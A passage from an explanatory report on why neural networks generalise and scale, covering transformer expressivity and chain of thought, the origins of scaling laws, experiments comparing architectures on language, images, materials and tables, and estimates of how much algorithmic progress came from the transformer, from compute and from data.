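A preference for simplicity can also mislead. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, detecting grass is a simple way to lower the loss, but it fails for a cow on a beach. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a problem that puzzled engineers for decades is probably such a shortcut, and that learners should sometimes avoid simple solutions. Wilson's guarantee doesn't help here because it covers only new examples from the same source as the training data.

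### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A rule can be short to write down and still take many steps to carry out. For example, a text might list swaps in a row of five numbered cups, such as first and third, then second and fifth, and the task is to give the final order. There are only 120 possible orders, so a very simple machine can solve the task by reading the text once and updating the order after every swap.

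A transformer that answers immediately can't work this way. It processes all the words in parallel, and its number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence, however long the text is. It could combine neighboring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs into groups of four, and so on. With one round of combining per layer, ten layers would handle 1,024 swaps, but a longer list would need more layers. Goldblum and colleagues note that in practice transformers solve problems like this inefficiently and tend to learn shortcuts that fail on new cases.

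Theorists describe this limit by comparing transformers to circuits, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, and numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with fixed depth and a size that grows no faster than a power of the input length. This is consistent with universal approximation, which allows a new and larger network for every input length, because the circuit results apply to a single design that has to handle inputs of any length.

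Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, gets around the limit. After adding each token, the model reads the whole text again, so writing 1,000 tokens gives it 1,000 passes through its layers. For the cups, it can write the new order after each swap, so each step needs only the last order and the next swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, using T written steps. The table shows how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps for an input of length n.

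| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cups |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in such a time (the class P) |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable limit of at least n steps, where n is the input's length, a slightly higher limit lets transformers solve problems they otherwise can't. For example, transformers can solve some problems in about n^2.2 steps that no transformer can solve in about n². Earlier results showed a difference only between a limit and its ninth power. The paper gets its finer result by padding the input with meaningless symbols, so that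 a large limit becomes small relative to the input's length.

Some of the theory rests on unproved assumptions. Theorists have proved that a transformer whose numbers have a fixed precision can't solve the cups task in one pass for lists of every length. For the more realistic case, where precision grows with the length of the list, they only conjecture it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that, as of August 2026, nobody had even shown that TC⁰ is smaller than P. The bottom half of the table also has a practical problem. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) warns that running a large transformer for a number of steps that grows as a power of the input length probably takes too much computation to be practical.

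Either way, the limit applies to networks with a fixed number of layers, not to deep learning as a whole. A recurrent network does one step per word, so it could keep the current order of the cups in its state, although the fixed size of that state causes other problems. Looped transformers run the same layers as many times as the problem needs. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that they can reproduce any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds, without putting the steps into words. Gradient descent can train all of these networks, but the theorems, like universal approximation, show only that suitable weights exist. A network that could follow the cups might still learn a shortcut.

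### Where scaling laws might come from

Theorists have also tried to explain why the loss falls along such a regular curve. A popular explanation is that the data already contain power laws. In English, for example, the hundredth most common word is about a hundredth as frequent as the most common one. Suppose that a language model learns many separate skills, starting with the most common, and that the kth skill accounts for a share of the loss proportional to k^(−1.5). After the model has learned n skills, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to n^(−0.5), so learning four times as many skills halves it.

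Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that a scaling law doesn't need power laws in the data. They linked about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 connections, generated sequences by moving randomly from point to point, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. Nothing in these data follows a power law, but the loss followed one with both model size and amount of data. The best exponential curves had squared errors about 7 times as large as the power-law curves for model size and 24 times as large for amount of data. The data still affect how steep the curve is. The exponent for model size fell from about 1 for sequences of random word pairs to about 0.5 for real text.

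Barkeshli and colleagues also did the calculation for a program that only counts how often each point follows another. Its avoidable loss shrinks in proportion to one over the amount of data, which is a power law too. So a power law alone doesn't show that a model is a transformer, or even a neural network. The team suspects that the training recipe plays a large part in the power law for model size, which might disappear with the best possible training method for each size. Small models often fall short because training doesn't find a good solution, even though the model could represent one.

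Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, took a different approach and derived a scaling law mathematically for a simplified transformer. The model gets example points in its prompt and has to work out the straight-line rule that connects their inputs to their outputs. When the data follow power laws, the loss is

L = c₁·t^(−β₁) + c₂·N^(−β₂) + c₃·D^(−β₃) + c₄·P^(−β₄)

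where t is the number of training steps, N the width of the layers, D the number of layers and P the number of examples in the prompt. Each term shrinks only when its own quantity grows. If a company keeps widening its model and adds no layers, the third term eventually makes up most of the loss, and progress stops for a reason that has nothing to do with the limits of deep learning.

The same study shows how training data can push a network toward a general method. When the inputs in every prompt had the same statistical pattern and the prompts were long, a one-layer model made no errors by storing the pattern in its weights, but it failed when the pattern changed. When the pattern varied from prompt to prompt, the model had to learn a procedure that worked for all of them, and each extra layer helped by carrying out another step of that procedure. Gwern had conjectured something similar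 about diverse data and memorization. The study derives its result mathematically, although for a much simpler model and task than any real chatbot's.

### Predicting abilities

No existing theory predicts which abilities a model will have at a given scale, though such a theory would be the most useful one for forecasting. The idea of a list of skills comes closest. If researchers knew every skill and how much each contributes to the loss, they could predict what the next increase in compute would bring. Nobody has such a list, and models may not learn skills in a fixed order, since Baherwani and colleagues found that when a small model learns a skill depends partly on its random starting weights. Barkeshli and colleagues explain only the average loss, not individual abilities.

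The other results have similar gaps. Mingard and colleagues address only why large networks work on new data at all, which they distinguish from how to make a working network better. The theorems on chain of thought prove that some problems need more steps, but they don't show whether designing a drug or managing a company is one of those problems. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting such theorems to the behavior of trained models a central challenge.

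## Experiments that compare architectures on the same task

Theorists can't yet calculate how much the choice of architecture matters for a given task, so researchers measure it. They train networks of several designs at several sizes on the same task and plot how each design's error falls as the networks grow. The plots show whether one design's lead stays constant or grows with scale. The claim that AI progress depends on the transformer is plausible only if the transformer's error falls faster than that of its rivals.

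### Power laws before the transformer took over

In 2017, when the best speech and language systems were still recurrent, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*). They divided each training set into subsets, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the model size and settings that gave the lowest error on held-out examples for each subset. The work would have taken about 50 years on a single graphics chip.

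Error followed a power law in every field they tried. The last column of the table is worked out from their exponents.

| Task | Architecture | Exponent | Fall in error when the data double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | LSTM, recurrent highway network | 0.066 | 4% |
| Predicting the next character | Recurrent highway network | 0.094 | 6% |
| German–English translation | LSTM with attention | 0.128 | 8% |
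| Speech recognition | Two LSTM-based designs, one with attention | 0.299 | 19% |
| Image classification | Convolutional | 0.309 | 19% |

Two of these rows compare architectures. Unlike an LSTM, a recurrent highway network performs several layers of computation within each time step, but the two had the same exponent on word prediction to within 1 percent. The two speech systems also had the same exponent, although they encoded the sound and produced the text in different ways. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture lowers the line without making it steeper. If so, researchers could choose an architecture with less compute by comparing candidates on a small dataset, then scale up the best one.

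Kaplan, Henighan and their colleagues later confirmed that the power law holds for transformers and when performance is plotted against compute. The 2017 study's conclusion about architecture has held up less well. Its language and speech models all consisted largely of recurrent layers, so their designs were similar, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM has since turned out to depend on scale.

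### Ten language architectures and one recipe

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared a much wider range of designs in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained over 100 models, from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same English web text. Every model used the same vocabulary and optimizer and trained for about 524,000 steps, followed by 100,000 more on tests of language understanding. They then fitted a line to each design's results against compute. A higher slope means faster improvement, though these slopes use a different scale from the exponents above.

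| Design | Change from the plain transformer | Slope for loss | Slope for test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| GLU-Transformer | A different small network after attention | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Evolved Transformer | Adds convolutions, chosen by automated search | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Lightweight convolution | Convolutions replace self-attention | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| MLP-Mixer | Fixed mixing of input positions replaces attention | 0.32 | −0.03 |
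| Performer | Cheaper approximation of attention | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The plain transformer improved fastest with compute, though it was not the best model at every size. The Evolved Transformer had a slightly lower loss at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). A team that followed the 2017 advice and chose a design by testing small models could have picked the wrong one. People wanted the Performer because its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but roughly tripling its parameters cut its loss by only 2.7 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the plain transformer.

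Some designs with the same loss also had very different abilities. Three models in the study reached a loss of 1.61: a transformer with 738 million parameters, and much larger versions of the MLP-Mixer and the Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers. On SuperGLUE, a set of hard reading and reasoning tests, the transformer scored 78.3, the Funnel Transformer 68.0 and the MLP-Mixer 58.9. So the finding in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models with the same loss have similar abilities doesn't hold for every design. Tay and colleagues suspect that these tests require a model to compare parts of the input with each other, which is hard without attention.

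This is the best evidence in this group for the architecture claim, but the training recipe probably helped the transformer. The recipe closely followed that of T5, an earlier transformer, and gave every model the same number of steps, although Hoffmann and colleagues found that larger models need proportionally more data. Tay and colleagues also admit that they badly enlarged one design, the Switch Transformer, which sends each word to one of many sub-networks called experts. Its largest version did worse than one about an eighth of its size, and its slope for loss was only 0.23, but mixtures of experts like it have since become common in large language models.

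### Convolution against attention in images

In vision, the transformer's early lead over convolutional networks shrank once researchers compared the two on more equal terms. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats them like words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the design, reported that vision transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute as convolutional networks to reach the same performance, after training on the same 300 million images. The convolutional networks were ResNets, a design from several years earlier.

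In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) objected that many papers compared vision transformers with weak convolutional networks. They trained NFNet, a purely convolutional design from 2021, on about four billion labeled images without changing its architecture, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. They then trained the resulting models further on ImageNet, the standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared the best model's score with the published scores of vision transformers.

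| Model | Type | Pretraining, thousands of TPU-v4 core-hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

The NFNets' loss also followed a power law in compute. The best way to use more compute was to increase model size and training length at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found for language models. Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most to the performance of any "sensibly designed" model.

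Other work from the period had similar results. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a modernized convolutional network that matched or outperformed similarly sized transformers, including after pretraining on a larger dataset. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes a design mixing convolution and attention that reached 90.88 percent accuracy on ImageNet with about two thirds of the compute of ViT-G/14.

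The comparison still has weaknesses. Other teams had trained the transformers on a smaller version of the image collection, and Smith and colleagues estimated their compute from how fast they ran. The NFNets were designed for the chip in question and do less well on others. All four models in the table score within a quarter of a point of each other on a single test, which may be too easy to separate them. Even so, the result is strong evidence against the architecture claim for image classification. It doesn't carry over to language, where the convolutional designs of Tay and colleagues fell behind. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge a practical reason to prefer transformers for images, which is that similar components can process text and pictures in one model.

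### Training curves that overlap

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, studied whole training runs, whereas most scaling studies plot only the end of each run. They trained transformers with three blocks and about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict either the next piece of a small image or the next move in a chess game. They gave each model roughly the amount of data that makes the best use of its compute.

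The team then rescaled all the curves, measuring progress as a fraction of the full run and dividing the reducible loss by its final value. The rescaled curves for different model sizes lay on top of each other. For example, if a small model has a reducible loss of 0.8 at the halfway point and 0.4 at the end, a larger model that ends at 0.2 was at about 0.4 halfway. When the update steps shrank toward the end of training, as they usually do, the curves for different sizes differed less than those from repeated runs of a single size with different random starts.

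A simple loss formula explains much of this. Suppose the loss is

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

where t is the number of training tokens, p the number of parameters and L₀ the irreducible loss. To get the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, engineers have to keep the data term and the size term in a fixed ratio. Dividing by the final reducible loss then cancels p, so every size follows the same curve.

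Fully connected networks trained on an artificial problem also produced overlapping curves, so the effect doesn't depend on attention. This mildly supports the general claim. But the curves that overlap come from networks of different sizes that share one design and were trained on one task. Qiu and colleagues never trained both designs on the same task, so their result can't show that the two learn equally efficiently. They describe the experiments as a small-scale proof of concept.

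The finding may be more useful as a check on tuning. The curves separated when the team increased the data too quickly for larger chess models or used the same step size for fully connected networks of every width. In the second case, the curves differed even at small sizes, where the final losses were almost identical. A researcher comparing architectures could use this test to tell whether a design scales badly or was only scaled up with poor settings.

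### Materials, with the physics built in

Trikha, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models*, found a case where the plain transformer did very badly. Their networks had to predict a material's energy, the force on each atom and the internal stresses from the positions and types of its atoms. If someone rotates a crystal, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. EquiformerV2, a network for atomic systems, has this rule built in, while a plain transformer has to learn it from examples.

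EquiformerV2's loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.242, compared with 0.052 for the transformer. At those rates, EquiformerV2 would need about 17 times as much data to halve its loss, and the transformer would need about 600,000 times as much. With the most compute the team used, EquiformerV2 reached a loss of 3 and the transformer reached about 25.

However, the transformer had barely begun to learn. Most of the transformers got stuck predicting zero force on every atom, which gave a loss of 40, and they made real progress only above about 10^15 training operations. Even the largest EquiformerV2 runs used about 10^17 operations, roughly one three-millionth of what GPT-3 used. The team trained on at most a few hundred thousand of the 118 million materials in the collection, and they say they have too little data for a reliable transformer scaling law.

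We can also learn little about attention from this result, because EquiformerV2 uses a modified form of it. The experiment tested the effect of built-in geometry, which clearly helps when data are scarce but may matter less at scale. Trikha and colleagues note that the leading model of this kind at the time, EScAIP, doesn't strictly enforce the rotation rule. AlphaFold also moved away from strict enforcement between its second and third versions.

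### Tables of mixed data

Prediction from tables is the best-known case where deep learning lost to an older method. A bank, for example, might use a table with a row for each customer and columns for age, income and postcode to predict who will repay a loan. The older method, gradient-boosted decision trees, is the standard tool for this. A decision tree sorts rows with yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is above 30,000. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

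Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared three tree-based methods with four neural networks, two of them transformers, on 45 datasets. They limited the training sets to 10,000 rows and tried about 400 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. The tree-based methods performed better than the neural networks no matter how many of those combinations the researchers allowed.

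They then altered the data to find out why. When they smoothed the training answers, so that similar rows had similar answers, the trees got much worse and the networks hardly changed. This suggests that the real patterns are jagged and that the networks had been missing the jagged parts. Tables also contain many useless columns, which hurt ordinary networks more than trees. Finally, an ordinary network learns equally well when rotating the data blends its columns, so it makes no use of the separate meanings of columns such as age and income. The bias toward simple functions that helps networks elsewhere may therefore hurt them on tables.

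In early 2025 a neural network beat the trees on small tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presented a new version of TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables. A user gives it the labeled rows of a new table and the rows to predict, and it fills in the missing labels without changing its weights. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) found that it beat the other methods by a large margin on 33 datasets within its limits of 10,000 rows and 500 columns. One of the transformers that lost in 2022 could also compare rows with each other, so attention between rows alone doesn't explain the change. Pretraining on artificial tables probably explains much more of it.

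By 2026, which method worked best on tabular data depended on the kind of table. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared trees, ordinary neural networks and the 2025 version of TabPFN, all with standard settings, on up to 3,030 datasets and found that none was consistently best. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared newer pretrained models with tuned trees and ordinary networks on 142 datasets. The pretrained models were clearly best on half of the datasets and tied for best on another 20 percent. They did badly on tables with more than 100,000 rows and when the test rows came from a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Several of the researchers developed models in the comparison, and four work for Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, so their reporting of these failures makes the study more credible.

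Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), which accepts up to a million rows, took first place on the TabArena benchmark in September. Every other method in the top ten was also a pretrained model or an automated system that combines many models. Tuned fully connected networks still gave the best results on large tables, on new groups and on predictions about later dates, although TabPFN-3.5 tied with its best rivals on new groups and later dates when the tables had under 100,000 rows. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that older methods do equally well on hospital records.

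This history supports the claim that deep learning is general more than the claim that progress depends on the transformer. Tree-based models are still competitive, but deep networks now lead on most types of table. The transformer leads on many of these, but a much simpler network leads on the largest tables.

### Unequal tuning, shared data and small scale

The results of all these comparisons depend on how much effort went into each design. The clearest example is TabArena, for which Erickson and colleagues trained about 25 million models on 51 datasets. When they used the best single combination of settings for each method, CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, came first. When they used the same data and models but averaged the predictions of several differently tuned versions of each method, a neural network called TabM came first and CatBoost dropped to fourth.

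Small differences in tuning can also look like large differences in efficiency, because error falls so slowly with scale. In the 2017 character-prediction experiments, changing only the optimizer lowered the error by about 5 percent, which at that task's exponent would otherwise have taken about 70 percent more data. With a language model's compute exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss by 5 percent takes nearly three times the compute. Poorly chosen settings could therefore make a good architecture look several times less efficient than it is.

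Giving every method the same number of trials helps, but the effort is still unequal because researchers know from experience which settings suit a popular design and have to guess for an unusual one. Erickson and colleagues reduced this problem by agreeing on the ranges of settings with each model's developers where they could. Comparisons with other teams' finished models are harder to make fair. For example, *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) describes several designs trained under the same conditions, but the outside models in its tests had learned from far more data, which helps explain why they did better.

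Training every architecture on the same data removes one kind of unfairness but creates other problems. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the data affect how steep a scaling law is, so two architectures may have the same slope because they were trained on the same dataset. A fixed dataset can also rule out the change that matters most. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained each network only on the table it had to predict, which was reasonable in 2022 but excluded the pretraining that later made transformers competitive.

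Small experiments can also miss differences that become important at the frontier. Suppose two designs have the same reducible error at some small scale, and their errors then fall as power laws in compute with exponents of 0.10 and 0.11. With ten times the compute, their errors differ by about 2 percent, which a little extra tuning could hide. With a million times the compute, the design with the smaller exponent has 15 percent more error and needs four times as much compute to match the other. Most of the studies above cover a compute range of a few thousandfold at most, and the frontier is far beyond that range.

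Labs therefore take a risk when they use an unfamiliar design for an expensive training run. Tay and colleagues advise caution about designs that drastically change attention, and suggest that this risk may explain why most leading language models stay close to the original transformer. But engineers also learn more about tuning transformers from each of those models, so any rival has to compete with years of practice as well as the design itself.

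## Experiments that split past progress into compute, data and architecture

Compute, data and training procedures changed along with network designs over the past decade, so training two designs side by side shows which is better today but not how much of the progress came from better designs. Researchers have tried to separate the contributions by fitting statistical models to published results, and by training old designs, and training on old datasets, under controlled conditions. The training experiments suggest that switching from LSTMs to transformers improved efficiency far more than any other change to the network itself, and that this gain grew with the size of the training run.

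### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times less compute it needs to match an old one. If the old method reaches a certain loss with 12 units of compute and the new one reaches it with 3, the gain is 4. "Method" here means everything except the amount of compute, including the architecture, the optimizer and the balance between parameters and data.

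The gain can change with scale. Suppose the reducible loss is A·C^(−a) for the old method and B·C^(−b) for the new one, where C is the compute. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old method needs (A/B)^(1/a)·C^(b/a) operations. Dividing by C gives

gain = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is constant, so the improvement is scale-invariant. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute, so the improvement is scale-dependent. For example, if a is 0.10 and b is 0.15, using 100 times the compute makes the gain 10 times as large.

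*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts improvements by whether they depend on large amounts of compute, comparing each one with its predecessor at a baseline level of compute and at a higher one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives an example of each kind in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces the memory that attention needs. Its inventors tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it looked unimportant until models grew. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, helped models of every size.

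### Estimates from published results

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which the same number of parameters and tokens gives a lower loss each year. By their fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (range roughly five to 14). At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it contributed more than better methods did.

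Ho and colleagues called the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation, since they saw no gain that large in their data. They put the transformer's gain at 7.2 times, with a range of 3.3 to 46. Because gains multiply, they should be compared by their logarithms, and on that scale 7.2 is about a fifth of 22,000. But the formula behind the 7.2 assumed that a transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion, about 4.6 percent, at every size. As a result, the estimated gain barely grew with scale, from 6.6 times for runs of 10^22 operations to 7.2 times for runs a thousand times larger.

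Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a more basic problem. Labs choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are. A lab with better methods may be able to lead the market with a modest amount of data, so an estimate based only on data and loss will understate how much data matter. The estimate of progress divides the yearly fall in loss by the exponent for data, so too small an exponent makes progress look too fast. Ho and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.04, while experiments that varied the data and kept the method fixed gave about 0.37. Taken at face value, that would make the estimated yearly rate about nine times too high.

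Whitfill calls this a first pass. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because the labs with the best methods often have the most data too. In his simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year was estimated at 93 percent or 16.5 percent, depending on which tendency was stronger. He recommends experiments in which researchers set the compute and the method themselves.

### Removing one improvement at a time

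In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss is poor, since the model gives the right token a probability of about one in 200, but it was the lowest that every version could reach.

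| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's calculation | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary codes for word position | The original transformer's codes | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Simplified normalization (RMSNorm) | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the step size | The 2017 schedule | Under 1.05 |

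The combined gains were smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a 2017-style transformer by reverting the activation function, normalization, position codes and schedule together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, while multiplication predicted 21.7. (Comparing individual training curves instead of fitted lines gave 2.7 and 5.9 times.) Their explanation is that the parts of a network suit each other, much as a Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

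They then added estimates from other papers for changes they couldn't test well at this size: 2 times for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied with the 7.9, these give about 76 times, which is still a factor of about 290 short of 22,000.

### A gap that widens

To test whether scale could explain the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained the modern transformer, the 2017-style transformer and an LSTM at many sizes on the same web text. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million. The researchers subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the remaining loss for each design. The last column is calculated from the fitted exponents.

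| Design | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | About 1,700 times as much |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | About 2,400 times as much |
| LSTM | 0.067 | About 31,000 times as much |

The lines for the two transformers are nearly parallel, so the refinements since 2017 reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale. The LSTM's line is clearly flatter. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target of 4.4. Extending the lines to the compute of notable models in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

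The switch from Kaplan's advice to the Chinchilla rule, under which data grow as fast as parameters, is scale-dependent in a different way. Gundlach and colleagues ran no new experiments for this part. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula is right,

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and calculated what following the older advice would have cost. With 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the older advice gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, and its loss is 2.22. The Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, and its loss is 2.12. The small difference matters because loss falls so slowly: the Chinchilla rule could reach 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute. The penalty for following the older advice is close to zero at about 10^19 operations, and by the same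 formula it is about sevenfold at 10^23. Nobody knows which models really followed Kaplan's advice, so this is an estimate of what the correction was worth to labs that had.

### The arithmetic for 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended all their results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their trend value for notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, by logarithms | Grows with scale? |
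|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a 2017-style transformer, sized by Kaplan's advice | 352 | 72% | Yes |
| Kaplan's balance of parameters and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% | Yes |
| Later refinements and mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% | Assumed not to |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% | |

The product 352 × 3.7 × 2.6 is about 3,390, which differs from 3,360 because of rounding. The shares are calculated from base-ten logarithms, with 2.55 for the transformer out of a total of 3.53. The figure of 22,000 from Ho and colleagues is about 6.5 times 3,360. Better data, better tokens, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation might explain the gap.

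The transformer's share is 72 percent here and about 20 percent in the earlier estimate, mainly because the earlier formula didn't account for the transformer's advantage growing with compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what forecasters counted as a steady flow of new ideas came from the transformer, which became more valuable as companies spent more on compute.

### Why the choice of baseline matters

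Suppose a lab trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using about four times the compute each time and never changing the design. According to Gundlach and colleagues, its models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the runs grow. But the models stay twice as efficient as a transformer without experts. Gains over an old baseline can therefore keep growing without any new discoveries, and even certainty that gains over the LSTM will keep growing exponentially is no reason to expect improvement on today's transformer.

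Measured progress would therefore slow if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and illustrates it with a deliberately extreme formula, capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but raising A further has no effect. Under this formula, any limit on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, would also limit the benefit of better methods.

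### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest runs in these experiments used roughly 10^17 operations, but the figure of 352 is for runs about 100,000 times larger, so small errors in the exponents lead to large errors in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25 percent in either direction. When they held the loss at 10^16 operations to its measured value, the total gain in 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. When they changed the exponent alone and let the curves shift, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. Scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in either case, so that conclusion is much more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

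The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned. The team searched equally hard for the best step size for each design, but took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 study, including a limit that let corrections travel back only 32 tokens. They found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, while the field has spent years learning to scale transformers, and they say better settings could narrow the gap or change its slope. They did test two of their choices. LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one at every size, and removing dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting, improved a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The result could also be biased in the other direction, because every model was trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues note that transformers may gain more from long texts than recurrent networks do.

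The study also stops in 2023, and newer work casts doubt on its claim that improvements within the transformer family don't depend on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two papers on mixtures of experts. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both, the gain grows with scale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2.

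In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) changed the scaling exponent, which describes how quickly a model improves with more compute. Their main method makes the network larger while it trains. A 7.4-billion-parameter model built this way matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of language tests with about 20 times less compute, and the advantage grew with scale. Some of that reduction probably comes from newer data, since GPT-3 dates from 2020, but the result suggests that a transformer can improve faster with compute without a completely new architecture.

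### Better data or better models?

Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed collection of text, so their results leave out nearly all the benefit of choosing better training text. AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. His example is Qwen3, a 2025 model that performs far better than Llama 2 from 2023, although their architectures and training setups are almost identical. He attributes nearly all the difference to data that are more plentiful and much closer to the tasks people test. To settle the matter, he proposed training an old architecture and a new one on both old and new data.

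In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes started with GPT-2 and ended with OLMo-2. They trained combinations of recipes and text collections with up to 10^19 operations. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

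At 10^19 operations, six years of better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and six years of better model recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times. The two kinds of improvement were nearly independent, and adding their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. Together they equal about 44 times the compute over six years, or a little under a doubling every year. Data account for about two thirds of this combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

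This doesn't contradict the 352-fold gain from the transformer, because every recipe that Patel and Han tested was already a transformer. The two studies roughly agree that later refinements to the transformer gave a low single-digit gain at small scale, although their figures cover different years and use different measures.

Patel and Han caution that model research still mattered, mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As networks and clusters of chips grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes very slow. Much of the work on models removed these obstacles. A method that lets a lab use a hundred times more compute may show no gain in a test at 10^19 operations, because older methods also work at that scale.

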